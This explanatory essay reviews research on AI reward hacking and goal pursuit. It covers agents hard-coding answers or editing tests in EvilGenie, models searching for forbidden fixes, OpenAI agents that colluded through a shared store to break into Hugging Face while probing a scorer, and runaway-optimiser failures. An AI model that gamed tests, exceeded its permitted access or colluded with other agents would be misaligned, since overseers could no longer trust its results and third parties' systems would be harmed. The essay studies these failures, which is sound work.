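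GPT-4o-mini never managed to edit the checklist in 10,000 independent attempts, but it succeeded in 2% of the 512 series of attempts in which it received feedback. Other models reached rates of up to 97%, and the more capable ones needed fewer rounds. Best-of-n with GPT-4o-mini would probably have missed this exploit, which the model found by reasoning about its low reward.

These models are now two years old, and the task offered no honest way to earn a high reward. The experiment shows that they could work out what an evaluator rewarded and would often act on it, but not whether they would have chosen honest work if it had earned the same reward.

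### Passing tests without solving the problem

Most problems in a later benchmark, *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), do have an honest solution. *EvilGenie* gave coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. Each agent had ten minutes and could read and edit the tests that checked its program. Nine problems, which Gabor and colleagues call ambiguous, had faulty tests that accepted only one of several right answers or contradicted the problem statement.

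The table gives results for three companies' own coding agents, which ran models from 2025. *Hard-coding* means writing expected answers into the program or copying them from the tests instead of computing them. A *heuristic solution* follows some method but doesn't solve the problem in general.

| | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear problems: hard-coding or altered tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.7% |
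| Clear problems: heuristic solution | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Ambiguous problems: hard-coding | 44.4% | 33.3% | 22.2% |

Outright cheating was rare on clear problems. The rates for ambiguous problems represent only four, three and two cases, too few to rank the agents, but they are much higher than the rates for clear problems. When the problem statement and the tests disagreed, the agents often followed the tests. They may have been aiming for a high score, or they may have reasonably guessed that the user wanted the tests to pass.

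A comparison with ImpossibleBench, a benchmark with deliberately wrong tests, suggests that the agents weren't willing to do whatever it took to raise their score. On that benchmark, GPT-5 cheated in about 0% of cases and Sonnet 4 in about 5%. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more willing to hard-code an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is wrong.

They also ran ten models in the same set-up, including newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no significant overall trend in cheating over time. The rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. But the problems stayed the same while the models improved, so the models may now cheat on harder tasks instead.

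The three detection methods differed a good deal in how well they worked:

- Held-out tests, which the agent couldn't see, exposed 14 programs that had passed every visible test. Seven were hacks, three were heuristic solutions and four were honest mistakes. Three other heuristic solutions passed the held-out tests as well.
- A check for edited or deleted test files flagged six of Gemini's solutions to clear problems. All six programs were correct, and in five cases Gemini had only deleted the test script after passing.
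- GPT-5, acting as a judge, missed no known hack on the clear problems and wrongly flagged one honest solution. On the ambiguous problems it made four errors.

The judge's record is limited evidence of its reliability, because Codex and Claude Code together produced only four hacks on clear problems. People reviewed 27 solutions, most of which a detector had flagged, so a hack that every detector missed would probably have gone unnoticed. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues cite worse results for LLM judges on larger codebases.

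### Searching for the answer

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested nine newer models on 20 repair tasks from three large software projects, Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM. In each task, the model received the project as it stood before a known fix and had to plan the repair. Gui had removed every trace of the fix and blocked the internet, so a model that looked for the fix could not find it. Each model attempted each task three times with the same tools and instructions.

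In many runs, the model began with honest work and turned to looking for an existing fix when that stalled. The models looked for later versions in the project's history, then in the version-control system's internal storage, and finally elsewhere on the machine. The table counts the FFmpeg and LLVM tasks on which a model searched any of these places in at least one run. It leaves out checks of installed packages on one build-system task, because Gui regards those checks as normal work.

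| Model | Tasks with an attempt, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | 9 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 4 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 |

Opus 4.8 made no attempt on the ten Linux tasks either. These counts are of tasks, each tried three times, so the rate per run is lower. Some entries are debatable. In two of the 42 cases in the table, the only recorded act was listing installed source code and libraries, which a programmer might do for good reasons.

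The written reasoning of some runs is much clearer. In a Linux task, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the original copy. When it found nothing, it went back to the user's request. In an FFmpeg task, GLM-5.3 Flash remembered that a fix existed and tried to download it, then worked out the repair from the code.

Gui calls this behaviour a "learned shortcut". On this reading, the models trained in environments that accidentally gave them access to the fix, so they were rewarded for looking for it and still look for it when there is no reward. This explanation fits the similar methods of different models, and also the difference between Opus 4.8 and most of the others, which had the same tools and instructions. But Gui did not train any model with and without such leaks, so the cause remains a hypothesis.

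The models may also have treated looking as acceptable. Gui's description of the instructions doesn't mention a rule against it, and a programmer at work would often be right to check whether someone had already fixed a bug. In audits Gui cites, cutting off the internet did not eliminate the behaviour, but it became less common when the prompt named the forbidden sources. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain part of it.

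### The attack on Hugging Face

An unclear instruction is a much less plausible explanation for why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a given weakness in a program to obtain a secret string. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

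Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the given weakness could not yield the string. Agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents used the store as a message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

Within hours, the agents worked out how to derive the secret strings without solving their tasks. But they believed that the scorer would check their records and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. According to METR, OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the strings. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents were pursuing a mistaken idea of the score rather than the actual score or the objective.

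The agents' written reasoning shows that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task, so they weren't simply maximising their own scores. Others recruited agents for such experiments by pointing out that the recruits had already seen a forbidden string and had no score left to lose. One agent, quoted in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

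This is strong evidence that the agents were trying to pass by whatever means they could find, but it amounts to fewer than 700 independent pieces of evidence because the agents ran on a small number of models and read each other's messages. METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, and it could not run new tests on the main model involved. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

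### Keeping several goals in balance

In all these cases, the models tried to get a high score. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) reports a different failure, in which LLMs pushed one quantity too far even though this lowered their reward. The paper examines whether LLMs resemble the "runaway optimiser" of AI safety arguments, a system that maximises one thing at the expense of everything else.

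*Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* (Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta) describes four tests, each lasting many steps. The model has to harvest a resource without stopping its regrowth, keep one quantity near a target, keep two quantities near their targets, or divide its effort between two goods with diminishing returns. After every step, it reads the new state and its rewards.

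Diminishing returns make a balanced split the best choice. If the reward is √x + √y and the model has ten units to divide between x and y, five of each gives a reward of 4.47, while ten of one and none of the other gives 3.16. If the reward were x + y, both choices would give 10, and there would be no reason to balance.

Both models in the original tests handled a single target. With two targets, both failed by raising one quantity far beyond its target, and one of the models increased its consumption at every step. With diminishing returns, both often put everything into one good. An explicit hint to balance the two helped a lot but didn't prevent every failure. The failures typically came after a period of good behaviour and long before the model's history filled its context window. The models usually didn't recover.

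The comparison with a runaway optimiser is only partly convincing. A system that maximised its reward would have stopped at the target, and one of the two models in the harvesting test took too little, which doesn't fit a general drive to take more. Pihlakas and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that reinforcement learning left the models with a default towards maximisation and that models tend to imitate their own recent actions. Imitation could explain even the accelerating consumption, because a model continuing the pattern 3, 4, 5 would choose 6.

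These explanations could be tested by starting the model with a history of falling amounts. If it kept lowering them past the target, it would be continuing a pattern. If it reversed course and raised them past the target, a bias towards maximisation would be more likely. *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* proposes a plan for finding out when and why models collapse into pursuing one goal. The finding comes from one group and does not appear to have been independently replicated so far.

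### Dangerous plans from a model without goals

A model might be dangerous even if it had no aim of its own and made no mistakes. Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) makes this case with a story about a model that only predicts text and has no goals, no memory between answers and no long-term plans. A user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, it replies with a short program that prompts the model for ideas, has it write code for each one, and runs that code.

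The model gives this answer because the program might work and because it learned to give good answers, not because it has paperclips as a goal. The program, however, is a simple agent because it has a goal and acts on it. If the user ran it, it might crash or place far too many orders. In the worst case, the copies of the model that it calls would improve the program until it became a powerful system whose goal is paperclips.

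Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from how good the plan is, and that an agent is just the most effective means available. Forbidding the model to call itself wouldn't help much, because it could recommend another model, or a technology that is dangerous whoever uses it.

The user in the story reads the program and doesn't run it. Veedrac concedes that it is easier to hold back when no agent is involved. *Agents are dangerous*, a wiki page, adds that agents, unlike written plans, can increase their own power to optimise. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* goes further, calling it clearly false that agency and optimisation power are independent.

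The best reply is that a model trained on human writing and human ratings will mostly suggest plans that people would write or approve of, and such plans respect many limits that nobody states. Veedrac admits that nothing in training selected for extremely good plans so far beyond the training data. To get them reliably, somebody would have to add a search that scores plans by the number of paperclips, or train the model on that result. Either would reward plans that ignore the unstated limits.

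Given this reply, the text predictor in the story is an unlikely source of danger, but the argument still applies to systems that use search loops or are trained on measured results, and both are now common. Many current systems also run the code they write, possibly before anyone has read it.

### Aims, habits and errors

A model can take the same action because of an aim, a habit or an error. It has an *aim* if it brings about a result by different means in different circumstances. A *habit* is a way of acting that training made likely, whether or not it helps. An *error* is a false belief about the situation or about what the user wants. Experiments can distinguish these causes because each would lead the model to respond differently to the same change.

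| Change | If it is an aim | If it is a habit | If it is a misread instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| State clearly that the shortcut is forbidden | The model looks for another way or hides what it does | It may continue, perhaps less often | It stops |
| Convince the model that the shortcut can't work | It stops or tries something else | It continues | It stops or tries something else |
| Block the usual method | It invents a new one | It repeats the old one or gives up | It tries other methods it thinks are allowed |

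No single test is enough to show whether a model pursues the objective it is given. A model that aims to please the user would also stop when told to, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere. A model's explanation of its reasons is useful evidence but, like a person's, it can be wrong.

By these standards, Gemini's deletion of test files looks like a habit. Gemini gained nothing from deleting them, and Gabor and colleagues suspect that it had learned to tidy up after itself. The searches for a fix are harder to classify. A model with an aim would move on when one place turned out to be empty, but training could also have taught the whole sequence. A useful experiment would be to tell the models truthfully that no copy of the fix exists and see whether they still look.

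The Hugging Face agents are the clearest case of models acting as if they had an aim. They invented new methods when old ones failed, and they knew that the attack was outside their task. Their false belief about the scorer explains which methods they chose, but not why they were willing to break into another company's systems. Even so, the aim may have come from the task, which was to obtain a string and pass.

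Evidence that a model has an aim of its own would have to come from situations in which neither the prompt nor the score favours that aim, such as ties in score. An experimenter could set 100 unrelated tasks, each with two solutions that score the same and are equally easy to write, but only one of which has some unscored effect, such as leaving the model with more access than it needs. A model with no preference would choose that solution 65 or more times with a probability of only about 0.2%. A habit could still produce this result if the solutions looked alike from task to task, so the effect would have to come about in a different way each time. Running the same test on a version of the model from before reinforcement learning would show whether that training had introduced the preference.
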